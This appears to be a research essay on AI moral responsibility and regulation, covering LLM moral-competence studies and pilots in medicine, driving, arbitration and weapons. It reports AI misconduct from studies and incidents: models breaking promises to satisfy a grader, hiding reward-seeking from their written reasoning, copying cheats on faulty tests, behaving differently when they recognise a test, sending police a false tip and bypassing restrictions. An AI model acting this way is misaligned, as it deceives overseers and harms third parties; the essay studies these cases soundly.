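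One difference between Beth and a new robot is that Beth already had values, which the brainwashers destroyed. Hakli and Mäkelä reply with another of Mele's cases, in which a devil creates someone with built-in values that she can't shed. But they add that such values need not come from an agent. This creates a problem for their argument, because evolution also builds values into people. Babies are born with a dislike of pain and a readiness to become attached to whoever cares for them, which they did not choose and could hardly shed. If people can be responsible despite this, built-in goals alone cannot excuse a machine, and it must also matter how much choice those goals leave it.

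Courtenage reaches a similar conclusion. He treats design as covert manipulation because it controls a machine's aims as well as its options. Adding randomness does not free the machine, since the designers chose to add it. Letting the machine rewrite its own code does not free it either, because the original design guides the rewriting. He thinks companies are different because their members have wills that the founders did not design. Yet he concedes that a design could be too abstract to have much influence. His example is a robot told to make people happy by being happy itself, and left to learn how. Such a robot might be free enough to be responsible, though Courtenage does not say how weak the influence would have to be.

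The hospital wants detailed control over the bed software so it can rely on the results, but the more the hospital's instructions determine a decision, the less reason there is to call that decision the software's own. Software told only to treat patients fairly and learn from criticism might be more of an author of its decisions, but a careful hospital would hesitate to connect it to the porters' order list.

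### Whom people blame

Ordinary people may blame machines regardless of what philosophers conclude. Lima and colleagues ran two online experiments with Americans, using real defendants' records from the COMPAS risk-scoring program. In one, 200 participants judged humans and AI programs that advised on whether to grant bail. In the other, 194 participants judged humans and AI programs that made the decision. Each participant read eight cases, four with a human and four with an AI program, and rated statements about responsibility from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

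Participants blamed humans and AI programs to a similar degree, but they blamed neither very much, which makes the similarity less striking. They thought humans were more responsible than AI programs for carrying out the task and overseeing it. They agreed most strongly that whoever gave the advice or made the decision should justify it, and for decision-makers the experiment found no clear difference between humans and AI. The statements they rated concerned only the adviser or decision-maker, so they could not blame the court or the software's maker instead. The participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general.

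Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans about 14 AI systems and 12 other things, with each person rating half of them. Two of the questions were how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. Each thing's moral agency score was the average of these two answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. An adult human scored 94.3, a Tesla self-driving car 54.6 and a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner 23.2. The car scored close to a chimpanzee and ChatGPT close to a cat, while a corporation scored higher than any AI system. Even a plate scored 9.3, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that anyone seriously thought the thing could do wrong.

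The moral agency scores did not simply follow how capable people thought each system was. Participants rated Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, highest among the AI systems for planning and self-control, but they gave it much less moral agency than the car. They may have been thinking of how much harm a car can do. They rated ChatGPT about as able to feel pleasure and pain as a rock, but still gave it some moral agency. *The Pragmatist Approach* cites research in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots were conscious. If both findings are right, people may be willing to hold a machine somewhat responsible without thinking it has free will.

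Like Schmitz and Bryson, Ladak and colleagues worry that people who see a product as a moral agent will hold its developers less responsible. They describe an earlier experiment by Stuart and Kneer that suggests this effect is limited. When a human, a company and a robot each chose a fertiliser that polluted groundwater, people blamed the robot least.

### Good judgement and something to lose

Moral competence is separate from being sanctionable. In the table below, an entity is sanctionable if a court can take something from it that compensates the victim or gives the entity a reason to behave better. Repairing it or switching it off does not count, because people can do that to any faulty machine.

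| | Sanctionable | Not sanctionable |
|---|---|---|
| Morally competent | A hospital doctor, who can lose money, her licence or her liberty | A machine that judges unforeseen cases as well as the doctor does, but owns nothing and has no goal that a penalty would frustrate |
| Not morally competent | A ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay a claim | The bed software that only compares two survival forecasts |

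Setting aside a million pounds to cover the bed software's mistakes would put it in the same cell as the ship. The money could compensate a family, but the software would overlook the lost request as often as before. The competent machine with nothing to lose would judge such cases much better. A hospital could reasonably let it decide them if a director answered for the results and an insurer paid for mistakes. Some systems that have neither competence nor anything to lose, such as the rapid-response alert, may also decide.

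List's three conditions for being fit to be held responsible do not involve sanctions. The competent machine could therefore meet them if it also had the information and control it needed, and it would then qualify for his licence without anyone else having to take over responsibility. If it gave the bed to the wrong patient, it might explain the mistake to the family and decide the next case better, but it would have no money to pay them. A regulator would have to require the insurance or financial guarantees that List also proposes. Hakli and Mäkelä would still doubt that the machine deserved any blame.

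## Do present systems meet the conditions?

No machine yet judges unforeseen cases as well as a hospital doctor. To qualify for List's licence in its own right, a system would need moral agency, enough information to assess its options, and control over which one it takes. Present language models can discuss a moral problem well, but there is much weaker evidence that they weigh the considerations consistently or that their judgements determine what they do. This evidence concerns language models and the agents built on them. Software that only compares two survival forecasts makes no moral judgements to test.

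### Imitating moral reasoning

Many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of other people, and even to the New York Times's Ethicist column, the philosopher Joshua May told the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. He does not think this shows that the AI understands ethics. In 2026, May, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and others published a roadmap in Nature for testing the moral competence of language models. It distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

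The roadmap's central concern is what it calls the facsimile problem. As Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. That data includes most of the dilemmas philosophers have published, along with the commentary on them. A model asked about two patients and one ventilator can therefore give a good answer by repeating what it was trained on, just as a student who has memorised last year's answers can pass this year's exam if the questions are the same. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the danger as a model that produces what looks like moral reasoning but has no stable commitments.

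An answer can draw on other people's writing without being an imitation, since doctors learn medical ethics that way too. It depends on which facts the answer is sensitive to. The roadmap recommends asking about situations the model is unlikely to have met, such as one involving artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. Testers should also change one detail at a time. The verdict on a husband who lies to his wife should change if he is hiding a surprise party, but not if he lies on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. Testers should vary the format too, because some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a brief reply.

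No test removes the difficulty that moral norms differ between cultures while a single model may serve all of them. May does not believe any current system is morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn that existing evaluations may not measure the moral reasoning that real decisions need.

### Whether the verdicts stay the same

A decision-maker who weighs moral considerations should be able to rank them, at least roughly. If she thinks wounding a bystander is worse than betraying a friend, and betraying a friend is worse than desecrating a temple, she should not think desecrating a temple is worse than wounding a bystander. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for circular rankings like this. They used one-sentence descriptions of seven sorts of wrong, including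 physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and asked the models which of two was worse. They presented all 21 pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, so each model produced twelve sets of 21 choices, for a total of 60 sets.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking when the researchers required only that the model favour the worse wrong at least half the time. If a coin had decided every choice, only about one set in 400 would have formed a ranking. But when the researchers raised the threshold to 90 per cent, only eight sets passed, six of them from one model, GPT-5.2.

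Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Even one exchange between neighbouring wrongs counts as a change, but some changes were large. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad. Averaging hid these changes and made four of the five models seem to share almost the same ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. A hospital that saw only the averages would have thought the models' values were much steadier than they were.

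The order of questions affects people's moral judgements too, and Wasson and colleagues do not claim that it affects models more. They also had to switch off the models' reasoning, because their method uses the probability of the first word of the answer. A model that works through both descriptions before answering might be more consistent. The study did not include Anthropic's models, for which those probabilities are not available, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

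Eight models with their reasoning switched on did better on a different task. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, wrote 1,000 short moral cases with the help of AI and asked each model to list what was morally relevant in them. They then added irrelevant details, an unrelated conversation, or a short story with a happy, neutral or unhappy tone, none of which should make a difference. The stories came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026). A separate program scored how similar in meaning the lists were before and after the additions. Lists for the same case averaged 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, while lists for unrelated cases averaged 0.57 to 0.69. The models often named more or fewer considerations after the additions, but the considerations themselves seem to have stayed much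 the same.

The paper points out that a model which gave every case the same vague list would look perfectly stable. Lists for unrelated cases did differ, which counts against the extreme version of this worry. A more serious problem for the hospital is that an average can hide one important omission. Suppose a model lists eight considerations for the last bed, then drops the clerk's lost request when some irrelevant detail is added. If the other seven still match at 0.86 and the closest match for the missing one is only 0.60, the average is 0.83, which looks fine.

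*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, had less encouraging results. It compared six models with non-philosophers. The models generally did better on standard dilemmas, which present little besides the relevant facts, but several did worse when the researchers buried those facts among irrelevant ones. The 2026 study used newer models and a different measure, so the improvement may be partly real and partly an effect of the measure.

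A model can also list the relevant considerations without weighing them well. It could identify both the lost request and the younger patient's better prospects every time, and still favour whichever patient's record it read first. The hospital could easily check for this by submitting every pair of records in both orders.

### Acting on a judgement

Moral agency also requires that a system's judgements affect what it does. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually another program, scores a language model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that score higher. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behaviour would be the same in either case as long as the grader rewarded what the developers want.

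*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows what its grader rewards or what its developers want. The researchers trained two copies of a late-training version of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed this. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The copy trained to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the copy trained to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. With a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

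The late version could keep a promise, since one copy usually did. But whether it kept one depended heavily on what it believed would be rewarded, and in some runs it acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning before breaking the promise. People would not call someone trustworthy who kept his word only when paid to. The experiment shows what reinforcement learning can produce, but these versions of o3 had received no safety training and OpenAI never released them, so it doesn't show how the models people use behave.

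*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested released models in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions forbade them to write code merely to pass such a test, but they could submit honest code or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent broke the rule. When agents could see in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent broke it, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

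These agents may have had some moral judgement and cheated anyway, because cheating on a programming exercise hurts nobody and an agent might reasonably take the acceptance as a sign that the rule no longer applied. Some of Vaid's results fit that explanation. A note admitting that the test was faulty cut copying by one model from 86 to 44 per cent, and in another experiment a warning from an honest teammate cut the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. The agents therefore responded to reasons to some extent. But in a further experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. The rejections should have stopped any agent that was relying on permission, and Vaid suggests that the cheats also showed the agents a method that worked.

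Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The weakness is therefore not common to all language models. The model may not have judged cheating to be wrong, however, since training could have produced a firm habit of reporting faulty tests. The result also does not show how Anthropic's models compare with others in general. Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

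Conduct outside a laboratory is harder to interpret because nobody has arranged a comparison. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending information to the police. The model submitted a tip saying that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report of 9 October, in which the company explains that the model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The police had marked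 the tip as spam and did not investigate it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's report also describes Claude models exploiting software flaws on outside servers and bypassing restrictions to get data that its owners charged for.

A person who sent that tip would have wronged the police and perhaps the victim's family. The model's instructions did not mention this wrong, and the model did not recognise it on its own, which List thinks a self-driving car must be able to do. One run of one of Anthropic's smaller models cannot show how often this happens, or why it happened here. The model may have failed to see that a false tip was wrong, or it may have been able to give the right answer if asked but never raised the question during its task. The two failures would be equally bad for the hospital, but they need different remedies, and a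 written ethics test would detect only the first.

### Knowing enough to choose

Some of Anthropic's models lacked the information they needed to assess their options during tests of their skill at attacking computer systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the models had been led to believe they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. A model in this position seems to have the same good excuse as a soldier who fires live rounds in an exercise after his officers have assured him that they are blanks.

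The excuse that a model believed it was in a simulation is weaker for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic edited the record of an incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then ran the model on it again. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. In other cases models did try to stop the task, and Anthropic thinks offensive actions like these are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack.

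A hospital system must be able to assess how reliable its own forecasts are. A forecaster is well calibrated if, among all the patients to whom it gives a 70 per cent chance of survival, about 70 per cent survive. Software can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about particular groups of patients. Suppose the bed software gives 200 patients a 70 per cent chance and 140 of them live. If 120 of these patients had pneumonia and 96 of them lived, while the other 80 had blood infections and 44 lived, the true survival rates were 80 and 55 per cent. The software underestimated survival for pneumonia and overestimated it for blood infections, so it could give the last bed to the wrong patient. A language model that states how confident it is also needs to be checked group by group.

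A well-calibrated system can still fail to notice that a fact is missing. If a laboratory has not released a blood result, a forecast made without it may be accurate on average but badly wrong for that patient. A careful doctor would ask where the result was. *Discerning What Matters* treats noticing such gaps as part of moral competence and tests for it. The hospital could also test for this by removing an important result from old records and counting how often the system asks for it before sending the order.

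### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Answering for a decision requires giving the reasons that actually produced it. Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, but someone who relies on that reasoning can miss why the model acted. Højmark and colleagues compared what two versions of o3 wrote with what they did. The models reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of runs, but their final actions were aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. In at least 7 per cent of runs, then, a model acted to please the grader without writing about it.

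The written reasons are some evidence of why the agents cheated. Vaid's agents often wrote that earlier acceptance had made a cheat legitimate. Experiments that changed only the label on the cheat support this explanation, because agents copied the cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted. Vaid also looked inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, for a pattern of activity associated with being told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 was the level for an agent working alone and 1 the level for an agent with explicit permission, agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted scored 0.49 and agents that saw the same cheat unlabelled scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this result adds only a little to the evidence from the label experiments.

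Changing the label is a better test than reading the explanation, and a hospital could use the same method. If the system tells the older patient's daughter that her father lost the bed because his chances had fallen overnight, the hospital can restore the earlier figures and run the case again. If the order stays the same, the fall in his chances was not the reason that mattered, or at least not the only one. Testing a single reason takes minutes, but the work takes much longer when several reasons would each have been enough, because removing any one of them doesn't change the result.

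### Rival verdicts

Most philosophers who ask whether existing systems are moral agents answer no, though they have considered different kinds of system. In January 2025, Semler argued that language models and systems trained by reinforcement learning are neither agents nor moral. Semler concludes that they have no mental states, and so are not agents, both on the view that something has beliefs if attributing them is the best way to interpret its behaviour and on the view that beliefs are internal states that represent the world. Semler also argues that they are not moral because they have only a minimal level of the competence that moral agency requires.

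Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, discusses ChatGPT and the Super aEgis II, an armed sentry robot tested in the zone between North and South Korea. Erskine holds that a moral agent must be able to reflect on what it does, evaluate its reasons and act on the result. Present machines lack the "reflexive autonomy" that moral agency needs, so they remain the tools of the people and states that use them. Erskine expects people to reassess this as the technology develops. A reassessment is due, because ChatGPT in early 2024 mostly produced text for someone else to act on, whereas agents now carry out long tasks by themselves.

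Howells-Whitaker and Lazar considered these newer agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which combine a language model with memory, planning and tools. They think such systems at their best reason well, cooperate reliably and reflect capably on moral questions. But they deny that any of them is a person in Rawls's sense, partly because a person has the two moral powers over a whole life, while a running copy of a model may last a few minutes. Personhood requires more than moral agency, so their answer does not settle List's question.

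Others go further. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and invites doubters to test one on a dilemma of their own. This is a fair test of performance, but the facsimile problem still applies. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, holds that current reasoning models are "emergent agents" because they respond to reasons in a weak sense and act to preserve themselves, but attributes free intentional action only to future models whose personality stays stable over time.

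Part of this disagreement is about what a mind is, which no test of behaviour will settle, but the promise-breaking experiment is relevant to it. When Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about the grader, it went from mostly keeping a promise to mostly breaking it. We would expect this change if something like beliefs and goals were steering the model, so the result is some evidence against the claim that such systems have no mental states, and some evidence for the control that List requires. But the prospect of reward steered the model, which is evidence against moral agency and suggests that a system may become more of an agent without becoming more moral.

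On the evidence so far, a regulator could not license a current language model to make high-stakes decisions on the ground that the model itself is fit to be held responsible. The most favourable result is Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments, but it covers only one kind of rule in one kind of work.

### How many cases a licence would take

A regulator might judge a system only by how often it makes grave errors. Suppose it will license the bed system if there is good evidence that fewer than one decision in 10,000 is gravely wrong. By the 3/*n* rule for staged trials, the system must decide about 30,000 independent cases without a grave error. If its true error rate were exactly one in 10,000, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing so (0.9999 to the power of 30,000), which is why the rule gives 95 per cent confidence. A single hospital with one contested bed a night would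 need 82 years to collect that many cases, and fifty such hospitals would need about 20 months.

One grave error would not prove the system unfit, but the regulator would then need about 47,000 cases to have the same confidence. A good system can easily fail the simple version of the test:

| True rate of grave errors | Expected in 30,000 cases | Chance of passing with none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
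| 1 in 20,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 97% |

A system twice as safe as the standard requires would fail the test about four times in five. A maker who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a system at least ten times as safe as the standard requires, or a longer test that allows some errors.

The cases must also be independent. Three hundred old records, each reworded a hundred times, make 30,000 questions but far fewer independent cases, because a system that misjudges one record will probably misjudge many of its rewordings. The cases must also be representative of those the system will meet. If something like the lost request happens once in 2,000 decisions, 30,000 cases will include about 15 of them. Getting all 15 right shows, with the same confidence, only that the system fails on fewer than about 18 per cent of such cases. A regulator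 concerned about unusual patients has to deliberately collect many more cases like theirs and report the results separately.

Vaid's experiments suggest that a test can also be unrepresentative if it leaves out other systems' behavior. Models that rarely cheated alone cheated nearly every time once they saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. If the bed system will read decisions made by other hospitals' systems, the regulator should show it such decisions during testing, including some bad ones.

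All these calculations assume that the system treats a test case as it would a real one. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised an experiment as a test and chose what they thought the testers wanted to see. Suppose a system makes no grave errors when it recognises a test, but makes one in every 100 decisions otherwise. If it recognises every test case, it will pass all 30,000 but make about 100 grave errors in its next 10,000 real decisions, a hundred times the permitted number. More test cases of the same kind would not help, because the system would pass those too.

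Realistic test cases help a great deal. If the system mistook just 1 per cent of them for real cases, that would be 300 cases, and the chance that it would make no grave error in them is about 5 per cent. If it mistook only one in 1,000, that would be 30 cases, and it would have a 74 per cent chance of passing. The regulator therefore needs to know how often the system can tell a test from ordinary work, which is difficult to measure. Testing on real cases avoids part of the problem, if a doctor reads both records and can stop the order before the porters receive it. But a system that behaves well because a doctor is checking may behave differently when she stops, so the hospital would have to keep examining a sample of the system's decisions after the system began to decide alone.

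## What existing rules and deployments require

Utah is already running a staged trial in which an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, considers requests to renew prescriptions. Under the company's agreement with the state, doctors at first check every renewal before it takes effect, later check each one afterwards, and finally check only a sample. Other institutions have set terms for self-driving cars, AI that drafts rulings in building disputes, and weapons that select their own targets, and these terms differ a good deal in how much they leave to the machine.

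### Prescription renewals in Utah

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic's system. Both sides signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The system may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, but may not start a new drug or change a dose. The original list of renewable drugs has 192 entries, from vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban, and excludes controlled substances.

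A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle, and the system compares the label with a prescription database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness, and applies clinical guidelines to her answers. If her case falls outside the guidelines or the facts conflict, the system must refer her to a doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can send it to a doctor.

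Under the original plan, a doctor would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients. For the next 1,000, doctors would still review every renewal, but only after the system had sent it to the pharmacy. After that, they would review 5 to 10 per cent each month. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions of its own, and the state must agree, before that group can move to the second stage. By the 3/*n* rule, 250 renewals without a serious error would show only that the true rate of such errors is probably below 1.2 per cent. That is weak evidence of safety for a blood thinner, though doctors would still review every renewal in the second stage.

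Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. Where the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor also reviewed the case, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of them thought the renewal appropriate. When the system did not recommend renewal, doctors thought the system was too cautious 31 per cent of the time.

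For every 1,000 requests, the system would recommend about 720 renewals, about 22 of which neither doctor would support. It would hold back 280, about 87 of them unnecessarily. The system seems to err on the side of caution, but the 97 per cent figure overstates its accuracy. The second doctor saw only cases in which the first had not accepted the system's recommendation, so a second opinion could only raise the score. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

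After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found ways someone might deliberately misuse the system, and the state did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first stage. Fierce Healthcare reports that only 10 per cent of cases would be checked in the second stage, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the one in the signed agreement.

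The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This is a good defence of the first stage, but the board was worried about renewals without a doctor's oversight, which would begin only in the later stages. The two sides have since set up a joint working group. Federal law may also be an obstacle. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically lets AI handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its own rules and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

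### The doctor whose name is on the prescription

Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor. The company must have malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside its own money, and patients keep their right to sue. On paper, accountability can therefore be traced to a person, as Schmitz and Bryson want.

The agreement weakens that line in one respect, because Utah's licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber if she relied on the AI and never dealt with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy nevertheless tells the public that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched". The waiver is fair to the doctor, who might otherwise lose her licence over a record she had never seen. But it means that once renewals go straight to the pharmacy, the prescription will carry a doctor's name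 even though possibly no doctor has considered the patient's case.

It is uncertain whether a court would make that doctor pay. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not worked out liability for such errors, mostly because nobody has brought them a case. She thinks most of the drugs are low risk but warns that approval for one use of AI tends to lead quickly to many more.

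In September 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from treatments that people have approved in advance. Doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients and check the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them. To leave the first stage, the system must agree with doctors at least 95 per cent of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out a prescription.

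Utah had about 40 new proposals to consider when it briefed the medical board. Its slides, *Healthcare AI*, list several long-term ways to regulate medical AI systems. One follows the way doctors qualify, with federally evaluated training, a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and continuing discipline. A residency would suit a system that improves with supervised experience, but it is less clear what discipline would mean for software that has nothing a penalty could take away.

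### Cars with nobody watching the road

Nobody can check a self-driving car's decision to brake before the car acts on it, so Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires approval of the vehicle rather than of each manoeuvre. A minister may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring the road or standing ready to intervene. The government must also set safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

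It is hard to prove that a fleet meets this standard. Britain has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it was probably doing better than that. The average also includes drunk and reckless drivers, so a careful driver already does better than average. Regulators will have to rely largely on simulations, track tests and data on less serious collisions.

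Each authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how the car drives. The company must be reputable and financially sound. Regulators can fine it or suspend the authorisation, and it can appeal. A person in the driving seat generally commits no driving offence because of what the car does while driving itself, but she must take over when the car gives a proper warning. Under an earlier law, from 2018, anyone the car injures can claim from its insurer without first working out who was at fault, and the insurer may then recover the money from the manufacturer.

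This is close to List's second route, because a company has to accept responsibility before the car goes on the road. But the full scheme is not yet running. A government consultation on its details closed in March 2026, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. Rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. In July, Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reported that much of the rest still depended on further legislation. An encyclopedia article, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, gives late 2027 as the government's target for the full scheme. Until the scheme is running, it has no record of errors to judge it by.

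### An arbitrator that drafts

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which both sides agree to accept the ruling of someone they have appointed. On 3 November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) began offering an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that rely only on documents (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The name is misleading, since no case "is decided solely by AI", according to the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*.

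The parties submit their claims and evidence, then check that the system has summarised them accurately. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts a ruling with references to the record. A human arbitrator revises the draft where necessary and issues it. Both parties must agree to use the system; otherwise they get an ordinary arbitration. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* calls it a supervised workflow rather than a robot judge. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* quotes an AAA official who confirms that the human arbitrator remains responsible for the decision.

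Developers trained the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* on more than 1,500 past construction rulings, according to Aceris Law. The system cuts costs by 35 to 45 per cent and time by 20 to 25 per cent. Some of the saving presumably comes from arbitrators spending fewer hours on each case, which could also lead them to approve the system's drafts without careful review. We could tell whether this happens from how often arbitrators change the draft's outcome and how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

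The arbitrator's careful reading matters because the loser can do very little afterwards. American courts set aside arbitration rulings only on narrow grounds, such as corruption, evident bias or an arbitrator exceeding her powers, and not for ordinary factual mistakes. Arbitrators and the bodies that appoint them are also generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so a builder who wrongly loses £50,000 usually has nobody to recover it from. The same is true when no AI is involved. The parties to an arbitration accept these limits in advance, whereas the two patients waiting for the last bed have not agreed to any.

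### Weapons that select targets

American military policy requires less individual approval than the AAA does, even though its decisions may kill people. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve each target. A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing the area, time and type of target, and then leave the weapon to find individual vehicles.

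The US military must test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. Most of these weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. Some are exempt, such as certain systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The people who authorise or operate a weapon must follow the law of war, so a commander who uses one recklessly can face punishment. Someone whom the weapon wrongly injures in combat generally has no legal right to compensation from the United States, though commanders may choose to make a payment.

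No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. Countries have discussed international rules for them in a United Nations expert group in Geneva since 2017. The group's draft text would forbid autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the others. The group had to report to a conference in November 2026, but it works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly does not need consensus, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further talks, but its resolutions are not binding.

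The four sets of terms compare as follows.

| | Prescriptions in Utah | Cars in Britain | Arbitration at the AAA | US weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system decide? | Whether to renew a listed drug | How to steer, brake and accelerate | Nothing finally; it drafts a ruling | Which targets to attack, within a commander's limits |
| Does a person approve each case? | Yes at first, but not in later stages | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
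| What comes before admission? | Clinicians review the plan; doctors then check early cases | Proof that the car drives safely and legally unwatched | Training on past rulings, and both parties' consent | Realistic tests and, for most weapons, senior reviews |
| Who pays for harm? | The company, the doctor or an insurer, if a court finds them liable | The car's insurer, which may recover from the maker | Usually nobody | The government, if it chooses to |
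| What can the affected person do? | Ask for a doctor, complain or sue | Claim compensation | Ask a court to intervene, on narrow grounds | Almost nothing |

Human checking does not increase with the harm a mistake could do. Utah says two doctors must separately approve a prescription for acne cream in the first stage of deployment. Yet no one has to approve a weapon's choice of which vehicle to attack. Speed explains part of this, since a missile may leave no time for human review. Patients, doctors and drivers can also complain to the governments that write their rules, while people on the other side of a war cannot.

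### Legal rights to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

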